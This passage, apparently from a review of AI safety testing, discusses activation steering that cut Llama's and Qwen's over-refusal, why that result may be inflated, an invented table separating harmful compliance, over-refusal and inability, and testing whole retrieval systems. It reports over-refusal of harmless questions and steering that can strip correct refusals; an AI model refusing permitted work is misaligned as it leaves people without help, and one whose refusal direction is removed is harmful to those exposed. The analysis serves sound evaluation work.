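Here h is the activation at one layer, and α sets the strength of the change. The researchers add v at every token the model writes. Steering cut Llama's over-refusal from 53.4% to 4.3% (about 11 questions) and Qwen's to zero. They chose the layer and the strength using part of the test set, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

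The paper states that steering preserves legitimate refusals, but its results cover only harmless questions. The two averages differ in whether the texts were contaminated as well as in whether the model refused, so v may partly represent the absence of harmful text. Adding v could therefore make the model less sensitive to harm in general, including in harmful questions. In the same researchers' study of twelve tasks, removing a general refusal direction from Llama also removed most of its correct refusals.

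Questions the model could not answer from the supplied texts may also have inflated the original 53.4%. The prompt instructed the model to use only those texts, and some harmless questions came with only harmful texts, which may not have contained the answer. The judge could label a response as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, but had no label for missing information. If steering led the model to answer such questions from its own knowledge, those answers would count as an improvement even though the model had ignored its instructions.

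### What a safety test needs to report

The next table shows why harmful compliance, over-refusal and inability should be reported separately. It gives invented results for three systems, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions.

| System | Harmful: complied | Harmful: refused | Harmful: unable | Harmless: answered | Harmless: refused | Harmless: unable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
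| A | 10 | 85 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 85 | 5 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 60 | 45 | 5 | 50 |

All three systems comply with harmful requests at the same rate. A differs from the others in how many harmless questions it leaves unanswered, but B and C each leave 55 unanswered, for different reasons. B is too strict, while C can't find answers in its documents.

This difference matters when a developer tries to improve retrieval, which would help C answer harmless questions but also supply more answers to harmful ones. C complied with 10 of the 40 harmful questions for which it did not report missing information. If that share stayed the same once its documents contained every answer, C's harmful compliance would rise from 10% to 25%, while System A's would barely change.

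The system around a model also affects these rates, so testing the bare model isn't enough to establish that a product built on it is safe. In Zhan and colleagues' study, always adding documents raised Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers to the benchmark questions from 16.2% to 44.3%. When the model could choose whether to search, the rate was 29.1%.

A test of the complete system should use the same instructions, retriever and filters as the product, and developers should repeat it when they change any of these. It should combine harmful and harmless questions with clean and contaminated documents, and include documents with and without the answer. For example, when She et al. replaced BM25 with a retriever that matches texts by meaning, all five input guards changed their verdicts less often, but for some guards a larger share of the remaining changes were in the wrong direction.
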